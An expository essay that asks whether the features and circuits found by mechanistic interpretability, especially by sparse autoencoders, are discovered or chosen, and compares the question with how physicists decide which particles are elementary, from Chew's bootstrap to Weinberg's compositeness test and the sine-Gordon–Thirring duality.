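# Are the parts of a neural network discovered or chosen? Features, circuits and the comparison with elementary particles

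## What it means to split a neural network into parts

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to explain how it produces its outputs. Much of the work starts by splitting the network into simpler parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) compares the procedure with reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software, where researchers break the object into parts, propose a job for each part, and test the proposals. Proposing and testing jobs for the parts both depend on having split the network well.

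The parts that researchers report most often are features and circuits. A feature is usually defined as a direction in the network's internal numbers that corresponds to something recognisable, such as French text or a dog's head. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out one behaviour. A published list of a model's features could be a discovery of its parts or a chosen way of describing it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a small language model at the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) asked whether models are "composed of features" in some fundamental sense or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took no position, though they thought the recurrence of similar features in different models suggested that features have some existence beyond any one model. Particle physics is a useful comparison because its list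 of elementary parts also sometimes depends on the theory in use, and physicists have worked out in some detail what that dependence means.

A list of parts can depend on a framework without being arbitrary. Depending on a framework means that a researcher who started from other assumptions would have arrived at a different list, while being arbitrary means that nothing about the network favours the list over its rivals. Longitude, for example, depends on where people put the prime meridian, but once they have agreed on Greenwich, Lima's location determines its longitude.

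### Weights, activations and directions

A neural network turns a list of numbers representing its input, such as a sentence, into a list of numbers representing its output. It does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of numbers, called the weights, adds some constants, and often applies a simple non-linear function to each number separately. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, and then the weights stay fixed. The list that a layer computes for a given input is called an activation, and it changes from input to input.

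If a layer's list has 512 numbers, each activation is a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a mixture of the 512 positions in fixed proportions, and each activation extends along it to some degree. A neuron is the simplest case, a direction made of only one position. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) recall the best-known reason for taking other directions seriously. In some models that assign a list of numbers to each word, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". The difference between the lists for "man" and "woman" behaves like a direction for gender, which need not line up with any single neuron.

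*Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares a network's weights to a compiled program, its features to the program's variables, and interpretability to the attempt to recover something like source code. The analogy is good but limited because, as the talk acknowledges, training produces the weights directly and no source code ever existed. Interpretability researchers therefore can't compare their results with an original, as someone who decompiles ordinary software can in principle do.

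### Why single neurons would not do

Neurons were the obvious first candidates for parts, and some look like good ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle. They traced through the weights how earlier line and curve detectors feed these neurons, and when they set weights by hand to do the same job, the result largely mimicked the originals. But the same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. The researchers looked for a subtle feature shared by cats and cars and did not find one. Images they optimised to excite the neuron showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate cases.

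Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. In the language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be the exception in language models. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Only 5,203 of the neurons, under 2 per cent, received an explanation that captured more than half of the variation in their behaviour. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections in a network harder to study. As Olah and colleagues point out, if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

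In some places in a network, there is no reason to look at individual neurons. Modern language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Suppose someone applies an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation, to this list of numbers and builds the reverse transformation into the weights that read it. Every coordinate changes, but the network computes exactly what it did before, so its behaviour gives no reason to prefer the old coordinates to the new ones. This does not work where a ReLU acts on each number separately, because the result then depends on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues say that such places have a privileged basis. Whether the axes are part of the network or only part of how it is described therefore has a definite answer, but that answer differs from one place in the network to another.

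### The superposition hypothesis

According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are mixtures of features, and a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, because when one feature is present, a readout along a neighbouring direction picks up a little of it. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present in any one input, since collisions are then rare and a non-linear function can filter out the small errors. Under this hypothesis, a small network roughly simulates a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

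Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating perfectly separate directions away from the neuron axes can make every neuron a mixture, even though the directions still don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues give another route. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each call for a different next word. If the neuron comes on only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it comes on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though there are no hidden directions behind it.

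The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It adds that methods based on this hypothesis can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so their success does not settle whether superposition occurs in these models.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

The commonest of these methods is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its starting assumption is that each activation *x* is approximately a weighted sum of directions:

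x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here *b* is a constant offset, *d*₁ to *d*ₘ are the directions, and *f*₁ to *f*ₘ are their strengths for this input. The list of directions is called the dictionary, *m* is its size, and each entry is a latent. Many papers call the entries features, but Sharkey and colleagues note a preference for the more neutral word because "feature" has many other uses. Whether a latent is a feature of the model is also still in question.

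The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has numbers, so the equation alone doesn't determine the strengths. With 4,000 directions in 512 dimensions, for example, infinitely many combinations of strengths add up to the same point. Requiring nearly all the strengths to be zero rules out most of these combinations.

The encoder takes an activation and computes the strengths in one step, f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where the table *W* and the constants *c* are things the SAE learns. The ReLU makes every strength zero or positive. The decoder then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions together so as to make the following loss small on average:

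loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at one. Otherwise training could shrink all the strengths and lengthen the directions to match, which would cut the penalty without making anything sparser. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs this way on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries. After training, people or another language model look at the texts on which a latent is strong and write a label for it.

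The loss does not depend on what the network later does with the activation. Bricken and colleagues count this as an advantage, because they can use a latent's effect on the network's output as a separate check. It also means that a latent could help rebuild the activations and have a sensible label even if the network doesn't use it.

Before training an SAE, the analyst chooses which layer to read, how large to make the dictionary, how heavily to penalise density, and which texts to run through the model. The random seed, which fixes the SAE's starting weights, is arbitrary. The form of the penalty can also vary, and some newer designs drop it and keep only the *k* largest strengths for each input. Barez and colleagues describe SAE training as sensitive to both the starting point and the strength of the penalty. Researchers have repeated the procedure to measure how much the resulting dictionaries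 differ.

The size of the dictionary can change which parts an SAE finds, for reasons that have little to do with the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and would need two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE has room for nine latents, one for every combination, and needs only one. Suppose the blue and square directions are at right angles and each has strength 1. The two separate latents then incur a sparsity penalty of 2λ, while a single "blue square" latent, which points along the diagonal, incurs about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is equally good, so the loss is lower with the compound latent even if the network handles colour and shape separately throughout.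 Sharkey and colleagues observe that a large and sparse enough dictionary ends up with one latent per data point, which reconstructs all the data without explaining any of it.

### Circuits

A list of features doesn't explain how a network does something, so researchers look for circuits. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as part of the network's computational graph, in which the nodes are components or features and the edges are the routes by which one influences the next. In InceptionV1, for example, Olah and colleagues traced how detectors for wheels and windows combine into a detector for cars. The edges are causal claims, so changing the wheel detector should change the car detector, and researchers can test this by intervening.

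The nodes of a circuit may be neurons, whole layers, attention heads (the components of a transformer that move information between words) or SAE latents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats these as compatible descriptions of a network at different scales. But a circuit made of latents depends on the choices made in building the dictionary. Even flawless causal tests can leave open whether another dictionary would have given an equally good circuit with different nodes.

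### What researchers mean by "feature"

Some of the disagreement about whether features are real arises because the word "feature" has more than one meaning. In one sense, a feature is a basic unit of the network's own computation. Olah and colleagues used the word this way when they called features "the fundamental unit of neural networks". So did Bereska and Gavves (2024) in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, who define features as units that cannot be disentangled further and compare them to the cells of an organism. Researchers who share this definition still disagree about what counts as a basic unit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four candidates from the literature (neurons, directions, dictionary entries and the nodes of circuits) and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

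In everyday use, though, a feature is often a salient property of the input that the model represents, such as the language of a text. People can usually check whether a text is in French without any theory of the network's basic units, but it is harder to say which properties count as features. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, but objected that "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. They considered counting only properties that humans can understand, but objected that a model of protein folding might rely on chemistry that nobody yet understands. They tentatively settled on properties that would reliably have a dedicated neuron in a sufficiently large network, and admitted that this definition was slightly circular. They also noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features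 to be.

In some theories and experiments, researchers define the features at the start. Elhage and colleagues gave their toy networks lists of random numbers, each zero most of the time, and defined each number as a feature. With inputs like these, researchers can say exactly which features a small network has stored and how. A trained language model comes with no such list, so researchers have to estimate its features, as Shi and colleagues stress. A result about features defined this way applies to a real model only if the model has features of the kind the researchers assumed.

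Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal item that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. The philosopher Iwan Williams applied this distinction to interpretability in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). In a network, the vehicle might be a direction in activation space and the content might be dog heads. Williams found "feature" used for both within single papers. Olah and colleagues write that weights connect features, which can only be true of vehicles, but they also write of "dog related features", which are features of dogs and therefore content. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) add that the two uses go with different research questions: what a model represents (content)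 and which of its parts do the representing (vehicles).

In the coloured shapes example, an SAE with a "blue square" latent and an SAE with separate "blue" and "square" latents identify different vehicles. The content can still be the same, since on either account the network registers that the square is blue. Evidence that a model represents some property is therefore weak evidence for any particular list of internal parts. Conversely, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that identifying a vehicle does not by itself explain why it has one content rather than another, and suggests that part of the explanation is how later stages of the system use it.

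### Canonical units

The strongest version of the claim that researchers discover a network's parts is that there is one correct list and a good method will converge on it. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing necessary is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Based on experiments with dictionaries of different sizes, they doubt that SAEs find such a set, and they are unsure whether one exists.

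Under this definition, the problem with neurons is that they are not atomic in the sense that matters for explanation. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts is a single unit in the architecture, but it responds to several kinds of thing. Neurons do meet the conditions of uniqueness and completeness where the architecture privileges the axes, because the architecture then fixes a unique list of neurons, which together give the activation exactly. Researchers who use SAEs give up this guarantee of uniqueness in the hope of finding cleaner units.

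Failing some of these conditions is worse than failing others. An incomplete list can still be a list of real parts, as the list of chemical elements was when it included oxygen but not yet argon. A divisible unit may still be a real part at a coarser level, as a cell is. Only a failure of uniqueness bears directly on whether the parts are found or chosen, and even then much depends on whether the rival lists translate exactly into each other or conflict.

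## How physicists decide which particles are elementary

Physicists have considered several rival lists of elementary particles. Experiments ruled out some, while others turned out to be exactly equivalent to each other. In *What Is An Elementary Particle?*, Steven Weinberg (1997) reviews the criteria behind these lists. Weinberg helped create the Standard Model, the current theory of matter and forces at the smallest scales, but he begins by admitting that no one really knows the answer to the question in his title.

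He has no trouble defining a "particle" as any system whose only continuously variable property is its total momentum. A hydrogen atom in its lowest energy state is a particle in this sense, because its momentum and a few discrete quantities, such as its spin, describe it completely. A free electron and a free proton together are not a particle, because describing them requires two momenta. Everyone agrees that the hydrogen atom is not elementary, but it is harder to give a reason that also works for less familiar particles.

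### Knocking pieces out

Early in the twentieth century, physicists called a particle elementary if they could not pull or knock anything out of it. J. J. Thomson used an electric field to pull electrons out of atoms, which showed that atoms were not elementary. Nobody managed to get anything out of an electron, so physicists considered electrons elementary. Some radioactive nuclei emit electrons, which suggested that nuclei were composite too, and for years physicists believed that all matter consisted of protons and electrons.

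Physicists held that belief despite some strong evidence against it. When James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, most physicists assumed that it was a proton bound to an electron. Chadwick agreed, although he noted that an elementary neutron would explain the spin of nitrogen-14. The nitrogen-14 nucleus has roughly the mass of 14 protons and the charge of seven, so on the old view it had to contain 14 protons and seven electrons. Each of these 21 particles has half a unit of spin, and an odd number of half units cannot add up to a whole number. But the spectra of nitrogen molecules showed that the nucleus is a boson, so its spin must be a whole number. The spins of seven protons and seven neutrons do add up to a whole number if each neutron is a single particle with half a unit of spin. In 1936 Merle Tuve and colleagues found that nuclear forces act alike on protons and neutrons,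 so physicists had to count both as elementary or neither. A free neutron decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino, but physicists no longer conclude from this that it contained them.

Particle accelerators made the knock-out test useless. Collisions between protons produce particles called mesons, and collisions between mesons produce protons and antiprotons. The test would therefore imply that protons and mesons contain each other.

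The test had worked for atoms because atoms are loosely bound. Removing the electron from hydrogen takes 13.6 electron volts (eV) of energy, while the electron's mass is equivalent to about 511,000 eV. That is too little energy to create an electron, so the electron must already have been in the atom. When fast protons collide, they have enough energy to create new particles, so a meson that flies out may not have been in either proton. Werner Heisenberg (1976), in *The nature of elementary particles*, concluded that it may be meaningless to ask what such particles consist of, since high-energy interactions do not conserve the number of particles.

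Very strong binding also makes it hard to infer a particle's parts from its mass. Enrico Fermi and Chen-Ning Yang proposed that the pion, the lightest meson, is a nucleon (a proton or neutron) bound to an antinucleon. Together, a nucleon and an antinucleon have a mass equivalent to about 1,880 million eV (MeV), while the pion's mass is about 140 MeV. The binding energy would therefore have to cancel more than nine-tenths of the mass of the parts.

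### Nuclear democracy

Some physicists responded by giving up the distinction between elementary and composite particles. In *Elementary Particles?* (1964), Geoffrey Chew, a theorist at Berkeley, defended what he called democracy among the strongly interacting particles, a large family that includes protons, neutrons and mesons. He held that none of them is more elementary than any other and that each is a bound state of the others.

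Chew's argument started from the way these particles exert forces. A neutron and a proton can scatter by exchanging a meson, which carries the force between them. In a related reaction, a neutron and an antineutron merge into a meson, which turns into a proton and an antiproton. The same mathematical function describes both reactions, so the meson that carries the force in the first is an intermediate state of the neutron and antineutron in the second. Chew conjectured that every strongly interacting particle owes its existence to forces of this kind. Each particle would help to generate others, which would in turn generate it, and he called this the bootstrap.

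Some calculations supported Chew. Theorists had roughly reproduced the properties of a short-lived particle, the Δ, by treating it as a pion bound to a nucleon. They had assumed that the nucleon was special, as the electron is in the theory of atoms. When they eventually tried the same kind of calculation on the nucleon, it worked about as well as it had for the Δ, so Chew saw no remaining reason to rank the nucleon above the Δ. He also pointed out that even a simple composite has no exact list of ingredients. The deuteron, the nucleus of heavy hydrogen, is a proton and a neutron most of the time, but part of the time it is some other combination, such as a proton, a neutron and a pion.

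He left the electron, its relatives and the photon out of the democracy, and could not explain why they were exceptions. He also thought that a decisive test would need accelerators with at least five times the energy then available. But the programme kept its appeal for some years, and Gabriele Veneziano (1969), in *Elementary particles*, still presented the idea that particles are bound states "of each other" as emerging from the most promising theories.

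Heisenberg went further in a 1975 talk that Weinberg quotes. He said that a proton could consist of a neutron and a pion, a Lambda-hyperon and a kaon, or two nucleons and an antinucleon, and that these statements were "equally correct or equally false". He said the difference between elementary and composite particles had basically disappeared, and he called this the most important experimental discovery of the previous fifty years. Weinberg calls the conclusion "rather exaggerated".

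Even under nuclear democracy, physicists could not decompose a proton however they liked. Each of Heisenberg's combinations has to match the proton's electric charge and other conserved quantities, which rules out a proton made of two pions, for example. If the bootstrap had succeeded, physicists would have had very little choice. Chew hoped that only one set of particles would be self-consistent, and that it would be the set found in nature.

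### Fields in the Lagrangian

Meanwhile, another definition had become widespread. In quantum field theory, the basic ingredients of nature are fields, which extend through all of space, and a particle is a bundle of energy in a field. Physicists specify such a theory with a Lagrangian, a formula that lists the fields and their interactions and determines the equations the fields obey. By this definition, a particle is elementary if its field appears in the Lagrangian and composite if it does not, regardless of its mass or lifetime.

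Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, is a simple case. Its Lagrangian contains a field for the electron and a field for the photon, and physicists take the electron's mass and charge from measurement rather than deriving them from the theory. An electron can bind to its antiparticle, the positron, to form a short-lived atom called positronium. Positronium has no field of its own, and physicists calculate its properties from those of the electron and the photon. By this criterion, the electron is elementary and positronium is composite.

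The criterion was of little use for the strongly interacting particles until the 1970s, when physicists got a Lagrangian for them with the Standard Model. Weinberg lists its elementary particles as six kinds of quark, each in three varieties called colours; six leptons (the electron and its relatives); and twelve particles that carry forces, including the photon and eight gluons. Physicists now add the Higgs boson, discovered in 2012. The Lagrangian has no field for the proton, the neutron or any of the hundreds of mesons and heavier particles discovered after the Second World War, so all of these are composites of quarks and gluons.

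Nobody has knocked a quark out of a proton, and physicists believe that nobody can. Kostas Gavroglu (1988) explains in *Simplicity and Observability* that the force between quarks is weak when they are very close together and grows as they separate, so no quark escapes on its own. The proton's status therefore no longer depends at all on the old test. According to Weinberg, protons are composite because "that is the way they appear in the theory".

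Some philosophers and physicists objected that quarks could not count as elementary if no one could isolate one. Gavroglu replied that the theory of quarks itself rules out isolated quarks, so this objection relies on a criterion from outside the theory. He suggested that the theory should instead account for the particles, decays and magnetic properties already observed, and predict new particles and the absence of certain events. It should also explain why the constituents of a proton behave like nearly free points in high-energy collisions, which happens because the force between them is weak at short distances.

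Under the Lagrangian criterion, whether a particle is elementary depends on the theory, but experiments can still decide between theories. When Weinberg wrote his essay, physicists did not know how two force-carrying particles, the W and the Z, get their masses. A massive particle of this kind has one more spin state than a massless one. In the original Standard Model, the extra states come from an elementary field, while in a rival group of theories, called technicolor, they are composite. Weinberg wrote that, in a sense, the Large Hadron Collider was designed mainly to settle this question. The discovery of the Higgs boson there was strong evidence against the simplest technicolor theories, but it did not rule out more elaborate ones in which the Higgs boson is composite.

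### The deuteron test

In the 1960s, before the Standard Model, Weinberg looked for a way to tell elementary particles from composite ones without knowing the Lagrangian, and he found one that works for the deuteron. In the essay he plays down the result, because everyone had always assumed that the deuteron was a proton bound to a neutron. But his demonstration needed only ordinary quantum mechanics and measurements of slow neutrons scattering off protons, with no assumption about what happens at high energies.

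If nature contained an elementary deuteron as well as protons and neutrons, the deuteron that physicists observe would be a quantum mixture of the elementary one and a proton-neutron pair. Weinberg's *Z* is the probability of finding the elementary deuteron, and the compositeness, 1 − *Z*, is the probability of finding the pair.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Weinberg's compositeness relations*, give the test with modern numbers. The deuteron's binding energy *B* is 2.2246 MeV, about a thousandth of its mass. This energy sets a length,

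R = ħ / √(2μB)

where *μ* is about half the mass of a nucleon and *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. *R* comes to about 4.32 femtometres (fm, 10⁻¹⁵ metres), and it indicates how far apart the proton and neutron in a loosely bound pair tend to be. Two further lengths come from the scattering data. The scattering length *a* describes how strongly a neutron and a proton affect each other in the slowest collisions, and the effective range *r* describes how this changes as the collisions get faster. If *a* is counted as positive for the deuteron, Weinberg's relations are

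a ≈ R × 2(1 − Z) / (2 − Z)

r ≈ −R × Z / (1 − Z)

Both leave out corrections of roughly 1.4 fm, the range of the nuclear force. The relations give the following predictions for different values of *Z*.

| Probability *Z* of an elementary deuteron | Predicted *a* (fm) | Predicted *r* (fm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | −1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | −4.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −39 |
| Measured values | 5.42 | 1.77 |

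The measurements differ from the predictions for a fully composite deuteron by 1.1 and 1.8 fm, about what the neglected corrections should produce. If the deuteron were elementary half the time, the predicted effective range, *r*, would be off by 6 fm. Weinberg regarded the effective range as the telling quantity. *How much is the compositeness of a bound state constrained* (2022) quotes him as saying that the sign of a composite deuteron is that *r* is "small and positive rather than large and negative".

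The relations are too rough to give a precise value of *Z*. With the measured *a* and *r*, they give a compositeness of 1.68, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Li and colleagues traced the problem to Weinberg's simplifying assumption that the deuteron's coupling to a proton and a neutron is the same at every momentum. Without that assumption, they obtained a compositeness of 1, with an uncertainty of about 0.09. They also calculated a minimum compositeness, relying on the scattering data only up to a cutoff momentum. The minimum was 62 per cent with a cautious cutoff near the pion's mass and 93 per cent with a cutoff about three times higher. The review *Compositeness of hadrons, nuclei, and atomic systems* (2024) treats it as settled that the deuteron is mainly composite.

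Weinberg could not extend the argument to deeply bound particles. The relations are informative only if *R* is much larger than the range of the force, and *R* shrinks as the binding energy grows. For Fermi and Yang's pion, with a binding energy of about 1,740 MeV, the formula would give an *R* of about 0.15 fm. The neglected corrections would then be about nine times as large as the quantity they correct, and the slow-speed approximation behind the formula would also fail. More generally, according to *Structure and compositeness of hadron resonances* (2013), the value of *Z* depends on the calculation scheme, and observations fix it independently of any model only when the binding is weak. Weinberg's other conditions, listed in *Interaction and Identification of the Doubly Heavy Di-Hadronic Molecules* (2017), include that the particle is stable and that its parts have no orbital angular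 momentum.

Even for the deuteron, the test cannot resolve very short distances. Li and colleagues note that slow collisions cannot distinguish a small elementary core from a proton and a neutron that are very close together.

### Looking for structure inside quarks

Physicists look for parts inside quarks much as Ernest Rutherford looked inside the atom. Rutherford fired helium nuclei at gold foil and worked out from their scattering angles that the atom has a tiny, dense nucleus. CERN's *CMS looks deep inside quarks* makes this comparison when describing a recent search with the CMS detector at the Large Hadron Collider.

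If quarks had constituents, two colliding quarks could exchange them. The Particle Data Group's *Searches for Quark and Lepton Compositeness* (2024) describes how such exchanges would appear as a new interaction that acts only on contact. The same reasoning applies to leptons that share constituents. The interaction's strength is proportional to 1/Λ², where Λ is the energy scale at which the constituents would become apparent, so experiments can detect signs of structure at energies well below Λ.

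The CMS Collaboration (2026), in *Measurement of dijet angular distributions and search for beyond the standard model*, examined proton collisions at 13 trillion electron volts (TeV). When quarks or gluons scatter off each other, each produces a jet, a spray of particles whose direction the detector can measure. Point-like quarks mostly scatter at shallow angles, whereas a contact interaction would send more of them sideways. They compared the angles of about 1.7 million pairs of jets with detailed predictions and found no significant sign of structure. At 95 per cent confidence, they excluded values of Λ below 17 TeV if the new interaction partly cancels the ordinary one, and below 37 TeV if it reinforces it.

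These limits apply to a benchmark model in which only left-handed quarks, those with one of two possible spin orientations, take part in the new interaction. The data also differed slightly in shape from the predictions over part of the energy range. From the 37 TeV limit, CERN concludes that quarks, if they are composite, are probably no larger than 10⁻²⁰ metres, about a hundred-thousandth of the width of a proton. Weinberg argued similarly in 1997 that because quarks and leptons showed no visible structure, any energies involved in binding their parts must exceed several TeV.

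A search like this can show that a particle is composite but not that it is elementary, because finding no parts only limits how large or how loosely bound any parts could be.

### Elementary at one scale, composite at another

Physicists have changed how they see the Lagrangian criterion since the late 1970s, because they found that they could calculate how slow pions and nucleons behave from a Lagrangian with pion and nucleon fields and no quarks. Pions and nucleons are elementary in this theory and atomic nuclei are composite, while in the Standard Model all of them are composite. Both theories give correct predictions at low energies.

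The pion-nucleon theory is an effective theory. It is accurate within a limited range and does not describe the smaller parts that pions and nucleons are made of. It works because a slow particle cannot resolve fine detail. A pion with a momentum of 100 MeV has a quantum length scale of about 2 fm, more than twice the radius of a proton, so the quarks inside the proton affect the pion only through a few overall quantities. Physicists write down every interaction that the known symmetries allow, rank the interactions by how much they matter at low energy, and measure the strengths of the leading ones. At higher energies more of the interactions matter, until the method breaks down and physicists have to describe the quarks themselves.

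Bira van Kolck (2022) writes in *Weinberg's Compositeness* that compositeness is "tied to resolution", so one theorist's elementary particle is probably another's composite. Whether a particle counts as elementary therefore depends on the scale at which it is described. For a given range of energies and required accuracy, however, physicists can work out whether pion fields are adequate, and experiments can show that their answer is wrong.

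Weinberg thought the scales could still be ranked. He called quarks and gluons "more elementary" than nucleons and pions because the Standard Model applies over a much wider range of energies. He would not call them elementary without qualification, since the Standard Model is probably an effective theory too, and whatever replaces it at very high energies may contain no quark fields. Other physicists have rejected the ranking. *Duality, Fundamentality, and Emergence* (Castellani and De Haro, 2018) recounts P. W. Anderson's 1972 argument that high-energy physics is not more fundamental than the physics of bulk matter, because each level has its own properties and behaviour, which do not depend much on the details below. Anderson and Weinberg could still agree that a proton contains quarks, since their dispute is about what makes a level of description important.

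### One physical system, two formulations

Rival descriptions can also divide a system into different parts while covering the same range of energies with the same accuracy. Richard Healey, in *Physical Composition*, gives an example from classical optics. Physicists can describe a beam of circularly polarised light as the sum of a vertically and a horizontally polarised wave, or equally well as the sum of two waves polarised at 45 and 135 degrees. Conversely, they can describe vertically polarised light as the sum of two circularly polarised waves. Nothing in the light favours one of these choices, so Healey concludes that it has no privileged "polarization parts".

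Healey thinks some ways of dividing light are less optional than others. He calls the division of sunlight into wavelengths natural, because each wavelength is itself a solution of the wave equation and solutions add up without disturbing each other. But he warns that the same mathematics can break down almost any curve into waves, and that astronomers who believed the planets circled the Earth could match any observed path by adding enough circles to their models. Being able to write something as a sum is therefore weak evidence that the terms are its parts.

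Van Kolck shows that theorists may include a field for the deuteron in their effective theory or leave it out, and that the two versions usually give the same results for collisions between two particles. The deuteron is elementary by the Lagrangian criterion in the first version and composite in the second. When *Z* is close to 1, however, the version without the field needs an infinite number of interactions with precisely coordinated strengths, while the version with the field needs only a simple exchange. Van Kolck quotes Weinberg's advice that physicists may describe a system with any variables they like, but "if you use the wrong ones, you'll be sorry". He considers this difference in simplicity the strongest reason for calling a particle elementary.

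In an exact duality, two theories with different basic fields are completely equivalent. In the standard example, from the mid-1970s, Sidney Coleman and Stanley Mandelstam showed that two theories of a simplified world with one dimension of space and one of time are the same theory written in different variables.

One of them, the sine-Gordon theory, has a single field *φ* whose particles are bosons. The energy stored in the field at each point is proportional to 1 − cos *βφ*, where the constant *β* sets the strength of the interaction. This energy has infinitely many equally low valleys, spaced 2π/*β* apart. Suppose the field lies in one valley far to the left and in the next valley far to the right. Somewhere in between, it has to cross the ridge separating them, and the region where it crosses is a lump of energy called a soliton. The soliton can move, but it cannot spread out and vanish,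 because that would require lifting the field over the ridge along an infinite stretch of space. A soliton is an extended object with no field of its own in the Lagrangian, so by the usual criterion it is not elementary.

The other theory, the massive Thirring model, has a field for a fermion, a particle with half-integer spin like the electron, and these fermions interact with strength *g*. Coleman related the two constants by

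β² / 4π = 1 / (1 + g/π)

Under this translation, the soliton, which is a composite lump in the sine-Gordon Lagrangian, is the basic fermion of the Thirring Lagrangian. Conversely, when the fermions attract each other, the basic boson of the sine-Gordon theory is a fermion bound to an antifermion in the Thirring theory.

The formula shows why the two descriptions are useful in different circumstances. When *β*² equals 4π, *g* is zero, so a difficult problem about interacting bosons becomes an easy one about fermions that don't interact. When *β*² is a tenth of that value, *g* is about 28, and the fermions interact so strongly that theorists do better to work with the bosons. According to Castellani and De Haro, Coleman saw this as "a form of duality, or nuclear democracy in the sense of Chew".

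Elena Castellani's *Duality and 'particle' democracy* (2016) examines what such exchanges of status mean. Castellani and De Haro later argue that the two theories describe the same set of objects. Both contain the soliton and the boson, and they have exactly the same states, quantities and laws of motion. Which particle counts as elementary depends on which fields a physicist uses to write the theory down, so Castellani and De Haro regard being fundamental in this sense as a feature of the representation. Physicists have proposed similar dualities in three dimensions of space. In one of these, the first description has electrically charged particles as elementary and magnetically charged ones as solitons, and the second reverses the roles. Weinberg ends his survey with string theory, where he thinks it may be impossible in principle to pick out one set of strings as truly elementary, because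 theories with different kinds of string are often equivalent.

In the 1997 essay, Weinberg accepted that no purely empirical test separates elementary from composite particles, but he still found the distinction useful within a theory. He had sounded more sceptical in a 1995 piece that Healey quotes. There he wrote that physicists cannot "give a precise meaning" to statements about particles being composed of other particles, a remark that, taken alone, sounds like Heisenberg's.

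### Three ways of being theory-relative

Whether a particle is elementary can depend on which fields a theory treats as basic, on the scale at which the theory applies, or on which of several equivalent formulations a physicist uses. Each of these may have a counterpart in neural networks, where researchers choose a kind of unit, a level of detail and a set of variables.

None of these cases makes the answer arbitrary. A physicist who prefers technicolor to an elementary Higgs field can be wrong about which theory describes the world. A physicist who uses pion fields at too high an energy will get the wrong scattering rates. With an exact duality, no experiment can favour either list of basic particles. But Coleman's formula fixes how the two lists correspond, and a proposed list that does not translate into them is mistaken about the system. Two physicists who disagree about whether the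 soliton is elementary will still predict the same mass for it.

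## When mathematics guarantees a unique decomposition

Healey's beam of polarised light can be written as the sum of two waves in many different ways, and no property of the light singles one out. An activation vector can also be split in many ways. For example, (3, 1) equals 3(1, 0) + 1(0, 1) and also 2(1, 1) + 1(1, −1), and infinitely many other pairs of directions would also work. Anyone who claims to have found the right directions therefore needs a further assumption to pick them out. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) calls this a selection principle and notes that sparsity, the usual choice, can under suitable conditions reduce the infinitely many possible descriptions of a vector to one.

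### What sparsity adds

Sparsity can select directions only when there are many activations to describe. Suppose a researcher has thousands of activations in a plane, and each lies on one of two lines, along (1, 0) or (0, 1). Each activation can be described with just one of those directions, but describing it with (1, 1) and (1, −1) takes both. For example, (3, 0) is 1.5(1, 1) + 1.5(1, −1). If the researcher allows only one direction per activation, they have to choose the original pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that most rotations of a sparse description destroy its sparsity, whereas a description that always uses every coordinate can often be rotated without making it worse.

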